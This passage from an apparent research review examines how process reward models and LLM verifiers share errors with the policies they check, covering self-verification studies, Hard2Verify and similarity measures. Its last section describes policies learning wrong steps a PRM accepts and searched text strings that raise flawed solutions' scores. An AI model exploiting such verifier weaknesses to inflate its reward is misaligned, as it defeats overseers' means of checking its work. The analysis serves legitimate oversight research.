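The Mistral-trained PRM was 5 points better on the Mistral policy and 5 points worse on the smaller Llama policy, so familiarity seems to have outweighed any inherited blind spots. However, the training rollouts came from a different fine-tuned version of Mistral, so the blind spots may have been weaker than if the same policy had generated them.

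Qiao and colleagues tested unfamiliar problems separately from unfamiliar policies. The PRM's errors grew when they kept the policy the same but used geometry problems from a dataset left out of training. The overestimation they found with a weaker policy appeared even on familiar problems. Their remedy combines several PRM scores and gives more weight to the lower ones. This reduces overestimation when the scores differ, but no weighting can produce a low result if every score for a wrong step is high.

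A drop in a PRM's accuracy on a new policy is poor evidence that its errors on the old one were independent of that policy's errors. Suppose a PRM has the same backbone as policy A and was trained on A's rollouts. It accepts 30% of A's wrong solutions, of which 15 points come from general leniency, 10 from the shared backbone and 5 from inherited label errors. On an unrelated policy B, the last two sources disappear, but B's unfamiliar style adds 20 points, so the PRM accepts 35% of B's wrong solutions. It looks better on A than on B, even though half of its false positives on A come from errors it shares with A.

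### A crossed experiment

Separating these effects requires a set of PRMs in which the backbone and the training policy vary independently. The table continues the invented example with four PRMs, each tested on the wrong solutions from both policies.

| PRM's backbone | Policy whose rollouts it trained on | FPR on A's solutions | FPR on B's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 30% | 35% |
| A | B | 45% | 20% |
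| B | A | 20% | 45% |
| B | B | 35% | 30% |

The two PRMs trained on A's rollouts differ only in their backbone. The PRM with A's backbone has an FPR 10 points higher than the other's on A's solutions and 10 points lower on B's. This reversal indicates an effect of sharing a backbone with the policy. If A's backbone simply made a PRM more lenient, the FPR would be higher on both policies' solutions.

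With A's backbone held fixed, training on A's rollouts instead of B's lowers the false positive rate on A's solutions from 45% to 30%. Familiar style lowers the rate by 20 points, and label errors inherited from A raise it by 5. Training a fifth PRM on A's solutions, with labels from people or from B's continuations, could separate the two effects. This PRM would keep the familiar style without A's label errors, so its false positive rate on A's solutions would be 25%.

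The test would need the same problems for both policies, errors marked by people, and a threshold set separately for each policy so that the same share of correct solutions passes. With about 1,000 wrong solutions per policy, the standard error of the difference between two rates such as 30% and 20% would be about 2 percentage points.

Two studies have already run parts of this experiment. In *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) kept the backbone fixed at Llama-3.1-8B and trained PRMs on rollouts from either a Mistral or a DeepSeek model, with about 1.5 million step labels from each. Li and Li kept the training data fixed and changed the backbone.

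Li and Li's results include a PRM and a policy that both derive from Llama 2, MetaMath-13B and MuggleMath-13B. If the two shared errors, the MetaMath PRM should compare less well with other PRMs on MuggleMath-13B than on the Mistral policy. This was true against the PRM built on Qwen2-Math-1.5B, where the MetaMath PRM was 1 point better on the Mistral policy and 1 point worse on MuggleMath-13B. But against the DeepSeekMath PRM the pattern reversed, with the MetaMath PRM 10.4 points worse on the Mistral policy and only 7.6 points worse on MuggleMath-13B. With 500 problems, shifts of 2 or 3 points could easily be chance, and best-of-N accuracy doesn't show which wrong solutions each PRM accepted.

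## A 37-model test of verifiers on their own and others' errors

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu and colleagues had 37 ordinary language models judge answers from themselves, from related models and from unrelated ones. The comparison resembles the crossed experiment described above, which would use PRMs instead. Each model read a whole solution, reasoned about it and gave one verdict, so the results are only indirect evidence about trained models that score steps.

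### Models, tasks and pairings

The 37 models range from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Sixteen are base models, which have only been pretrained. The other 21 are post-trained, meaning their developers trained them further to follow instructions or to reason. The post-trained models are seven Qwen2.5 models, six Qwen3 models, four Llama 3 models and four that DeepSeek trained on solutions by its reasoning model R1.

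The nine datasets contain 8,546 questions. Six are existing benchmarks, including GSM8K, the science questions of GPQA and 963 questions from the AIME mathematics competition. Lu and colleagues generated the other three, which cover Sudoku, 4 × 4 matrix multiplication and 3SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true.

The verifier was prompted to act as a teacher marking a student's answer. The prompt contained the question and the solver's response, but no answer key and nothing to identify the solver. In self-verification, the solver and verifier are the same model. In same-family verification, they are different models from one series, such as two sizes of Qwen3. In cross-family verification, they come from different series.

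### Verifier gain

Accuracy is a poor measure of a verifier's usefulness. If a solver is right 80% of the time, a verifier that accepts every answer is also right 80% of the time. A verifier that accepts 75% of the right answers and none of the wrong ones has the same accuracy, but only the second is useful, because it filters out wrong answers.

Verifier gain, the precision minus the solver's accuracy p, tells the two apart. It can be rewritten as

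gain = p·(1 − p)·(TPR − FPR) / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

The first verifier has a gain of 0 because it accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate. The second has a gain of 20 points, the maximum for this solver, because the gain cannot exceed 1 − p. Strong solvers therefore tend to have small gains even with a good verifier.

The gain is meant to predict the improvement from resampling until the verifier accepts an answer. The prediction can fail because precision pools the accepted answers from all problems, while resampling returns one answer per problem. In the first section's example with evenly spread false positives, pooled precision was 82%, but resampling gave 65%. Lu and colleagues therefore ran the resampling for all 144 pairs of 12 solvers and 12 verifiers, and found that verifier gain predicted the improvement.

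### Stronger models and their own mistakes

The better a model was at solving problems, the more often it accepted wrong answers from itself and other models in its family. Verification helped least when a model checked its own answers and most when it checked answers from a different family.

The trend with ability doesn't by itself show correlated errors in the strict sense. In self-verification, a stronger verifier always checks the work of a stronger solver, whose remaining mistakes may be harder for any verifier to spot. This pairing also inflates verifiers' accuracy, since a model that accepted all its own answers without checking them would score higher as a verifier whenever it became a better solver.

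Holding the solver fixed and changing the verifier is more informative. Lu and colleagues came close to this when they studied how similar the solver and verifier were.

### Similarity between solver and verifier

For this test, Lu and colleagues used three models from each of four families, which gives 24 same-family pairs and 108 cross-family pairs. They used an embedding model to turn each solution into a vector, then measured how similar two solutions were by the cosine similarity of their vectors and averaged this over all the problems.

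Verifiers accepted more of a solver's wrong answers when the two models were more similar, both within and across families. Across families, the gain also fell as similarity rose. Within families, the gains were too small to show a strong correlation.

Embeddings mostly capture a text's subject and phrasing, so two solutions can have similar embeddings without containing the same mistake. The embedding model also cuts off text after 384 tokens by default. Unless Lu and colleagues changed this limit, the score for a long reasoning trace reflects only its opening.

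Their second measure of similarity avoids this. It is the average log-probability per token that the verifier assigns to the solver's text. Every model assigns high probability to some solvers' text, such as Llama's short, conventional solutions, so they subtracted each solver's average across verifiers. The slope against the FPR was +0.238 within families and +0.459 across them. The slope against the gain was +0.043 within families and −0.183 across them, so a closer match went with a smaller gain only across families.

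Subtracting each solver's average also leaves all solvers with roughly the same average similarity, so a solver whose mistakes are hard for every verifier to catch can no longer create much of the trend. Differences in how lenient the verifiers are overall could still contribute to it.

The family labels also don't match the models' backbones. DeepSeek made its four models by fine-tuning 2.5-generation Qwen models. With three models per family, 18 of the 108 "cross-family" pairs combine a Qwen2.5 model with one of these DeepSeek models, and another 18 combine a Qwen2.5 model with a Llama model. If a shared backbone causes false acceptances, the FPR should be higher in the first group, after allowing for differences in ability. If it isn't, later training would seem to matter more than the backbone.

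### Models that check themselves before answering

Lu and colleagues compared post-trained Qwen models with their base versions. Post-training raised solving accuracy by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. In self-verification, the post-trained models in both families accepted more wrong answers, rejected fewer right ones, and had smaller gains. Qwen3 also got worse at same-family verification. Both families improved at cross-family verification, Qwen3 especially, so post-training did not simply make the models worse verifiers.

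Lu and colleagues suggest that self-verification gains are small because reasoning models already check their work while solving, an explanation that doesn't involve favouritism. They found phrases such as "let me verify", "hold on" and "I made" in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of the DeepSeek models', compared with 1 to 2% for the older families.

Suppose a solver's first drafts contain 100 wrong answers, and its own check catches 70 of them. If it checks only after answering, its FPR is 30%. If it checks while solving and corrects what it catches, only the 30 mistakes that the check missed remain. The same check, run again, accepts nearly all of them, so the FPR approaches 100%. The solver has become more accurate, but further self-verification catches almost none of its remaining mistakes. An unrelated verifier that independently catches 70% of mistakes would still catch 21 of the 30.

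This fits Qwen3 well, but not Qwen2.5, which hardly ever checks itself in its solutions and still became a worse judge of its own answers after post-training. It also doesn't explain why similarity predicts false acceptance between different families. The phrase count includes unsuccessful checks too, since a model can write "wait" without finding anything.

Even where the explanation holds, the remaining mistakes are ones the model misses both as solver and as verifier. This suggests that sharing a backbone with the policy may be a bigger disadvantage for a PRM when the policy reasons at length, because the policy has already removed the mistakes that the backbone can easily recognise.

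### Tasks where checking means solving again

Verifiers were more accurate on datasets that were easier for the models to solve. Same-family and cross-family gains were also larger on those datasets, but self-verification gains showed no such pattern.

Some tasks were easier to verify than their difficulty would suggest. GSM8K, AIME, Sudoku and 3SAT had high verifier accuracy relative to solver accuracy, and larger gains in all three settings. A completed Sudoku grid can be checked by scanning its rows, columns and boxes. A matrix product offers no such shortcut, because the verifier has to do more or less the same multiplication again. Factual questions demand the same knowledge from the verifier as from the solver. (AIME may be a special case, since some models may have met similar problems in training.)

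A model that has to solve a problem again to check its answer will probably repeat its mistake. Mathematics is a relatively favourable domain for PRMs, but sometimes a PRM can check a step, such as expanding a bracket, only by repeating the calculation.

### Separating leniency from own-model errors

Prompted verifiers tend to be lenient. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, cites a language-model verifier with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on MATH-500. A model that often accepts its own mistakes could therefore be accepting other models' mistakes just as often.

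The medical image test by Jin and colleagues, introduced in the first section, separates the two with a regression on the six models' verdicts, which covered 20,394 wrong answers to 4,646 questions. In simplified form, the regression is

log-odds of acceptance = a_v + b_g + s_v·[v = g] + dataset and question terms

Here a_v is the verifier's leniency, b_g is how readily verifiers accept generator g's mistakes, and [v = g] is 1 when verifier and generator are the same model and 0 otherwise. The interaction term s_v is the part of the verifier's acceptance of its own mistakes that the other terms don't explain.

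For example, suppose a verifier accepts half of a typical model's wrong answers, so the odds of acceptance are 1. Suppose its own wrong answers are believable enough that other verifiers accept them at twice the usual odds. Leniency and believability together then predict odds of 2, or 67% acceptance. If the verifier actually accepts 80% of its own wrong answers, the odds are 4, and the odds ratio for the interaction is 4/2 = 2.

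The question terms allow for hard questions, for individual answers that are especially plausible, and for questions on which a particular verifier accepts almost anything. A verifier that accepts every wrong answer to a question it can't solve therefore contributes little to the odds ratio, though this would still be a serious weakness.

The last column of the table shows how much more strongly each model in the first section's self-preference test preferred its own answers when those answers were wrong.

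| Verifier | Odds ratio for own mistakes (95% interval) | Acceptance of own mistakes, if it accepts 50% of others' | Own-answer preference, wrong minus right |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 (7.37 to 9.87) | 90% | −1.0 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 (4.68 to 6.19) | 84% | +26.0 points |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 (3.63 to 5.25) | 81% | +10.0 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 (2.81 to 3.58) | 76% | +0.8 points |
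| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 (2.11 to 2.67) | 70% | −7.1 points |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 (2.06 to 2.62) | 70% | +13.9 points |

MedGemma has the highest odds ratio, but it favoured its own right and wrong answers about equally. Gemma-4 alone accounts for more than half of the 7-point average difference.

Whether a verifier favours all of its own answers or mainly its mistakes affects how a system can use it. If a PRM added the same bonus to everything its policy wrote, best-of-N would rank the candidates the same way, because they all come from that policy. A threshold set for that policy would also cancel the bonus. But if the PRM favours the policy's wrong answers over its right ones, neither best-of-N nor a threshold avoids the problem.

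Jin and colleagues don't identify the cause, which could be shared blind spots or a familiar style. Another experiment suggests that how the models interpret the image plays a part. When the models answered 1,503 questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, they were right only 8% of the time, and about three quarters of the new answers repeated the old mistake or were compatible with it.

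A narrower check, called MirageCheck, did help. The model answers again, turns the difference between its two answers into a specific visual question, and answers that question without seeing either of them. Averaged over models and datasets, the FPR was 39.5%, compared with 58.9% for the best competing method. The model's weights stayed the same, so at least some false acceptances came from how it checked rather than what it was unable to see. However, the reported averages imply that it also accepted fewer right answers, about 62% compared with 74%, so part of the improvement came from greater strictness.

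### Agreement on the same wrong answer

Giving models the same multiple-choice questions and checking whether they choose the same wrong option is a more direct way to find shared errors than looking at verdicts. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) did this with two public leaderboards in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Expected from random wrong choices |
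|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer raised the agreement by 6.6 percentage points and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6. Accuracy mattered more on HELM than on Hugging Face. The HELM regression predicts about 74% agreement for two unrelated models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, compared with 60% for two average ones. Sharing a developer added only 2.2 points. A strong verifier from another company may therefore share more errors with a strong policy than a weak verifier from the policy's own developer does.

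Models may also be related in ways that are not publicly known. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

They also worked out what happens when one model, the judge, supplies the answer key for grading another. The judge marks an answer correct when both models choose the same wrong option, and marks it wrong when only the graded model is right. Suppose both models are wrong on 15% of questions, and the graded model alone is right on 5%. If their wrong choices match 60% of the time, the graded model's measured accuracy is 0.60 × 15 − 5 = 4 points too high. If they chose at random among three wrong options, their choices would match a third of the time and the two errors would cancel. On the leaderboards, judges mostly overrated models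 weaker than themselves, especially those from the same developer, and underrated stronger ones.

Random wrong choices are a weak baseline, however, because some wrong options would tempt almost anyone. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) reanalysed both leaderboards with a baseline that accounts for differences in question difficulty, and the excess correlation shrank considerably or reversed. Whether models share errors "beyond chance" therefore depends on what the baseline includes. Errors that models share because a question is hard aren't correlated errors in the strict sense, but they still limit what a second model can catch.

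Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that adjusts for the models' accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

κ uses the probabilities that the models give to each option. Suppose there are four options, and two models each give the right one an average probability of 0.7. If the models were independent, they would agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3²/3 = 0.52. If they agree 70% of the time, κ is (0.70 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.38.

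This adjustment doesn't remove the effect of shared difficulty either. If both models are certain of the right answer on the same 70% of questions, and pick wrong answers independently and at random on the rest, their agreement is 80% and κ is 0.58, even though they share no tendency towards any particular mistake.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark the free-text answers of 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to be right, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). The correlation between a judge's similarity to a model and the score it gave that model averaged 0.84 across judges. After controlling for the judged model's accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. These scores combine right and wrong answers, so they show a bias towards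 similar models but don't measure the FPR.

In a separate analysis of 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with accuracy. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty wasn't a major cause of this trend.

Models from the same family don't always share more errors than models from different families. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. Their average errors on each question had a correlation of about 0.65 by measures that limit the influence of outliers, and pairs from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than other pairs. Removing suspected mistakes in the answer key changed little. Most of the shared error in that task was common to all the models, so switching families would not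 have avoided it.

### From prompted judges to trained PRMs

Unlike these judges, a PRM learns from step labels, which may correct some of its backbone's errors. Goel and colleagues tested a related idea by training larger models on the answers of smaller ones, across 12 model pairs and 15 language tasks. The larger models started at 75.1% accuracy and gained 7.4 points on average. They gained more on tasks where the two models' errors were less alike. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap.

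They also looked at questions that the smaller model got right but the larger one got wrong even after training on the true answers. When trained on the smaller model's answers, the larger one got 42.2% of these right. Labels can therefore pass on knowledge that a backbone doesn't readily supply. By the same reasoning, a PRM might learn more from a labeller whose mistakes differ from its backbone's. The Qwen team, however, used a Qwen2.5 judge to label data for a Qwen2.5 PRM.

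Using a different kind of judge may not be enough to avoid shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared prompted language models with two commercial "decision models" on marking work against a rubric. The two kinds of judge made correlated errors, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. This could be due to shared training or to conventions that the human markers followed but the rubric didn't state, and the data can't separate the two.

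Lu and colleagues' results also don't imply that a developer should pick the PRM least similar to the policy. Their verifiers are general models that can reason about an unfamiliar solution before giving a verdict. Many PRMs are trained on a narrow range of solutions and score each step in a single pass, and the previous section showed how badly they can do on a new style. If such a PRM is less similar to the policy, it could share fewer of the policy's mistakes but misjudge more steps. Goel and colleagues' measure can't yet be used to tell which effect is larger, because it requires multiple-choice answers or fixed classes. They name process supervision as a setting to study once there is a version for free-text reasoning.

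## Hard2Verify: checking frontier models' proofs step by step

In Lu and colleagues' test, verifiers gave one verdict per solution, on questions whose answers a program could check. Olympiad proofs often have no such answer, so a verifier has to judge the reasoning itself. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts labeled every step of olympiad solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, three leading models of 2025. All three also served as verifiers, so the results show how well each caught its own mistakes and those of the other two.

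### How the experts labelled the steps

The 80 problems come from recent competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam. Each model wrote one solution per problem, divided into steps. Pandit and colleagues dropped unusable solutions, such as those with a few very dense steps, which left 200 solutions with 1,860 steps in total.

A team of 52 annotators, 35 of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, marked the steps with the official solutions at hand. Marking took 90 minutes per solution on average, and three rounds of review followed. The project took more than 500 hours.

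A step counts as wrong if it contains a mistake, skips a case, misapplies a theorem or relies on an earlier wrong step. In one solution, Gemini proved an equality at a single point and then treated it as true everywhere. Any later step that uses the general claim also counts as wrong, even if its own algebra is sound. PRM800K's labellers would have stopped labelling at the first mistake.

By this standard, 780 of the steps are wrong, and only 42 of the 200 solutions, including 4 by Claude, are correct at every step.

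### Why the best PRM's score halved

Pandit and colleagues score verifiers by the true positive rate and the true negative rate (TNR), which is the share of wrong steps that the verifier rejects, or 1 − FPR. Their balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, as in ProcessBench's F1, so a verifier scores well only if both rates are high. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct accepts 98.4% of correct steps but rejects only 10.1% of wrong ones, which gives it a balanced F1 of 18.4, compared with a plain average of 54%.

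The last column of the table gives the score for naming the first wrong step in a solution, the same task as in ProcessBench. (The gpt-oss models are OpenAI's open-weight models.)

| Verifier | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Balanced F1, all steps | Balanced F1, first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 83.1 | 52.5 |
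| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 60.4 | 39.3 |
| UniversalPRM-7B | 80.0% | 48.4% | 60.3 | 26.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.0% | 37.6% | 53.5 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 87.1% | 28.0% | 42.4 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5% | 22.1% | 35.5 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 98.4% | 10.1% | 18.4 | 2.5 |

On the first-error task, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 58.0 and 2.5. The weaker prompted models accept nearly every step, right or wrong. The Qwen PRM also accepts most wrong steps, but it rejects about a tenth of the right ones, so it rejects 44% of the solutions that are right throughout.

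The fall doesn't measure errors that the PRM shares with a policy, because several things changed at once. The problems are harder and mostly open-ended, whereas the Qwen team's training problems all had known answers, and stronger models wrote the solutions. The labelling rule also hurts the PRM's score on all steps, because the judge that labelled its training data stopped at the first error. The PRM therefore had little chance to learn that steps built on an error are also wrong.

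The PRM scores are also less certain than the others. Pandit and colleagues used 100 of the 200 solutions to set the PRMs' thresholds, and the Qwen PRMs' percentages are consistent with testing on only the remaining 100. If so, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B found the first error in 23 of 82 flawed solutions.

### Three models marking one another's proofs

The table shows how often each model accepted wrong steps and right steps by each of the three.

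| Verifier | Claude's steps: wrong / right accepted | Gemini's steps: wrong / right accepted | GPT-5's steps: wrong / right accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 38.3% / 95.9% | 75.1% / 98.9% | 74.9% / 98.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.5% / 87.6% | 25.4% / 92.9% | 21.6% / 85.1% |
| GPT-5 | 19.5% / 94.3% | 26.0% / 92.1% | 20.6% / 96.2% |

Gemini and GPT-5 both accepted more of Gemini's wrong steps than of any other model's. Of the 181 wrong steps in Gemini's solutions, Gemini missed 46 and GPT-5 missed 47. Pandit and colleagues connect Gemini's result to earlier findings that models have trouble correcting themselves. Gemini's results alone would suggest that it favours its own mistakes, but GPT-5 had nearly the same trouble with them.

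Gemini's row alone can't show whether Gemini is worse at catching its own mistakes than other models' or whether those mistakes are hard for any model to catch. Comparing verifiers on the same steps helps to tell these apart. If Gemini had a particular weakness for its own mistakes, it would miss more of them than GPT-5 did, but it didn't. The result is similar for GPT-5's 199 wrong steps, of which GPT-5 missed 41 and Gemini missed 43.

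This comparison still can't rule out a moderate preference. With 181 steps, the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, even if the steps are independent. The steps aren't independent, because one mistake can make many later steps wrong, and a verifier that catches the mistake will tend to reject those steps too.

GPT-5 may also not be a neutral comparison, since it could share some of Gemini's blind spots. The rates don't show whether the two models missed the same steps. The number of Gemini's wrong steps that both missed would be about 12 if their misses were independent, and could be as high as 46 if they had the same blind spots.

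GPT-5 and Gemini differ more when judging correct steps. GPT-5 accepted 96.2% of its own correct steps, while Gemini accepted 85.1% of the same steps. The two were nearly equal on Gemini's correct steps. This is some evidence that a model favours its own correct reasoning, but there is no evidence that GPT-5 or Gemini favours its own mistakes. The models in Jin and colleagues' medical image test did favour their own mistakes.

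Claude was much better at catching its own mistakes than the other models' mistakes. All three verifiers were best at catching Claude's mistakes, but GPT-5 and Gemini did only 1 to 6 points better on them than on the others. Claude was probably too weak a verifier to follow the stronger models' errors. Counting by steps may exaggerate the gap, since Claude's solutions average 12 steps and the others about 8, so catching one early mistake can settle the verdicts on more steps.

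Research on whole proofs faces the same difficulty. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) reports that all but one of the models it tested judged their own proofs less accurately than other models' proofs. It concludes that models struggle to recognise their own mistakes, but a model's proofs may be hard for anyone to judge. It can also be a mistake to treat a judge's higher scores for its own answers as bias, because, as *Play Favorites* (2025) points out, those answers may really be better.

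*QEDBENCH* (2026) addresses both problems with a regression that adjusts for the experts' grade, the judge's general strictness and the proof's difficulty. With these adjustments, Gemini scored proofs from its own model family 0.033 higher, Claude 0.002 lower and DeepSeek 0.014 lower. These effects are small compared with the judges' tendency to grade too generously. They also combine good and bad proofs, so they could hide a stronger preference for mistakes from the judge's own family.

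### Stronger models make more coherent mistakes

*Variation in Verification* measures the effect of the generator's strength more systematically. It pairs 15 generators with 15 verifiers, using the same 14 open models and GPT-4o in both roles. The verifiers judge whole solutions to 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 language-reasoning problems.

Stronger generators fail mainly on harder problems, and that alone could make their mistakes look harder to catch. The comparison of wrong answers therefore uses only problems that every generator got wrong at least once in 64 attempts, with one wrong solution from each generator per problem.

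Even so, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Taken alone, this gap could reflect shared errors, because Qwen3-32B is from the verifier's own family. But in all three subject areas, nearly all the verifiers rejected a smaller share of wrong solutions when the generator was stronger. Two verifiers that reason at length showed the same trend.

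The proposed explanation is that a strong model's wrong solution is internally consistent. It may miss a case early on and then follow logically from there, whereas a weak model is more likely to contradict itself, make basic arithmetic errors or never give a final answer. GPT-4.1-mini checked 98,782 wrong solutions for such surface errors and found fewer in those from stronger generators.

A weak generator can therefore gain more from verification than a strong one. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma-2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma-2-9B. Filtering both models' solutions with GPT-4o cut the gap to 2.5 points, a 75.7% reduction. Over the full problem sets, filtering mostly closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger generator.

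Mistakes may also become harder to catch as a single policy improves during training. A fixed PRM could then miss a growing share of them even if the policy never learns to exploit it.

### Checking compared with solving

Pandit and colleagues also compared how often the three models wrote right steps with how often they judged their own steps correctly. On nearly every problem, the second rate was higher. Pooling the steps of all the solutions gives these figures:

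| Model | Own steps that were right | Own steps it judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 80% |

They take this as a hopeful sign that a verifier may not need to be as capable as the model it checks. But a verifier that accepts every step would match the first column, so exceeding it is a low bar. Claude exceeded it by 27 points on its own solutions, but accepted three quarters of the wrong steps in the two stronger models' solutions.

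### Longer thinking and repeated judgments

Pandit and colleagues tested three OpenAI models that can reason at low, medium or high effort before they answer. More effort raised each model's balanced F1 on all steps.

| Verifier | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 59.7 | 61.8 | 70.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 61.5 | 64.2 | 74.6 |
| GPT-5 | 76.3 | 83.0 | 85.8 |

Pandit and colleagues then tried to match the high-effort score of gpt-oss-20B by taking a majority vote over 4 to 16 of its low-effort judgments of each step. The vote did no better than a single low-effort judgment. They suggest that a verifier has to work through a proof in order, so several low-effort attempts can't replace one high-effort attempt.

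Repeated errors would also explain the result. If each short judgment has a 70% chance of accepting a particular wrong step, a majority vote of 15 judgments accepts it 95% of the time. Voting corrects occasional errors on steps the model usually judges well, but makes errors more likely on steps it usually misjudges.

Another option is to reject a step when any one of the judgments rejects it. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, did this with eight runs of a newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, and caught about 90% of Hard2Verify's wrong steps. If a run has a 25% chance of catching a mistake, at least one of eight independent runs will catch it 90% of the time, while a majority will do so only 3% of the time. This method also raises more false alarms. If each run rejects a correct step 3% of the time, at least one of the eight will reject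 it 22% of the time.

To reduce false alarms, Barkallah and colleagues had the model rewrite each proof as separate modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and check them one at a time. In one solution, an early result shows that a set can't contain both d and −d, but a later lemma treats this as if it meant that all the set's nonzero elements had the same sign. With the two statements side by side, the model caught the error. Over eight runs, this method caught about as many wrong steps as checking the whole proof at once, and wrongly flagged 28% fewer correct steps.

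A verifier may also miss a mistake it can recognise. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-8B accepted a step that simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44. They compared the model's hidden states just before it rejected a wrong step with those just before it accepted a wrong step. The average difference gave a direction towards strictness, which they added to the hidden states while the model checked new solutions. Qwen3-8B then redid the sum and got x + 59. Its weights hadn't changed, so it could already do the arithmetic and had missed the mistake because it was too lenient. Making the model stricter everywhere also made it reject more correct steps, so Zhou and colleagues adjust the direction for each solution.

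### Verifiers from 2026

The solutions in Hard2Verify come from 2025 models, so the results for GPT-5.4 mini show a newer verifier catching older models' mistakes. Mistakes by models released around the same time as the verifier are probably harder to catch.

Barkallah and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 on 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, in which mathematicians had found 24 errors. When it read each proof whole, it found 54% of the errors in one run, and additional runs found almost no others. When it checked modules instead, it found 66% in one run and 71% with additional runs. GPT-5.5 seems to miss many of the same errors each time. It also decided which of its criticisms matched the mathematicians', so the percentages depend partly on its own judgment.

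Strong verifiers can also be too strict. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 accepted 112 invalid proofs and rejected 95 valid ones, nearly always because it penalised them too harshly. The smaller Intern-S2-Preview-35B accepted 251 invalid proofs and rejected only 17 valid ones. In an example from *LemmaBench* (2026), Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 accepted every step of a proof, but GPT-5 rejected one step over an unjustified clause that the proof never used.

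*AdvancedMathBench* also compares the errors GPT-5.5 makes when writing proofs with those it misses when checking them. When its own proofs failed, the most common cause was a bad overall strategy (43.6%), ahead of faulty reasoning (27.7%). Of the invalid proofs it wrongly accepted, nearly 90% had reasoning or structural errors. The errors a model makes when writing proofs may therefore poorly predict which ones it will miss when checking them, though the comparison also depends on which kinds of error were common in the proofs it checked.

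## Training a policy against a process reward model

Hard2Verify tested verifiers on a fixed set of proofs, but a policy trained on a PRM's scores changes in response to them. It may learn to write wrong steps that the PRM accepts, even if it rarely wrote such steps before.

### Rewording a solution and breaking its logic

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested three open PRMs: two from Skywork, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The Skywork PRMs estimate the chance of success, so the team used the last step's score. For the Qwen PRM, which looks for wrong steps, they used the lowest step score.

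They first had GPT-4o edit solutions from ProcessBench. Some edits changed only the wording, while others broke the logic by inserting an unfounded assumption or by changing the question but not the solution. The table shows the average change in score for the two larger PRMs.

| Edit | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Insert an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
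| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both PRMs ignored rewording, as they should. The Skywork PRM missed most of the unfounded assumptions, though this may be partly reasonable for a model that predicts success. One inserted assumption is that two numbers are both greater than 20, which need not change the final answer. The Qwen PRM gave some of these solutions a score near 0 and left others almost untouched. (The paper's text contradicts its own table on unrelated questions, since it describes the Skywork PRM as the one that reliably notices them.)

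Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluent writing instead of checking reasoning. That conclusion seems too strong for the Qwen PRM, whose score fell by about 0.8 on two kinds of broken logic.

They also searched directly for short strings of text that raise the scores of flawed solutions. The search worked well against the smallest Skywork PRM, only slightly against the larger one, and not against the Qwen PRM.

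### High scores for wrong answers

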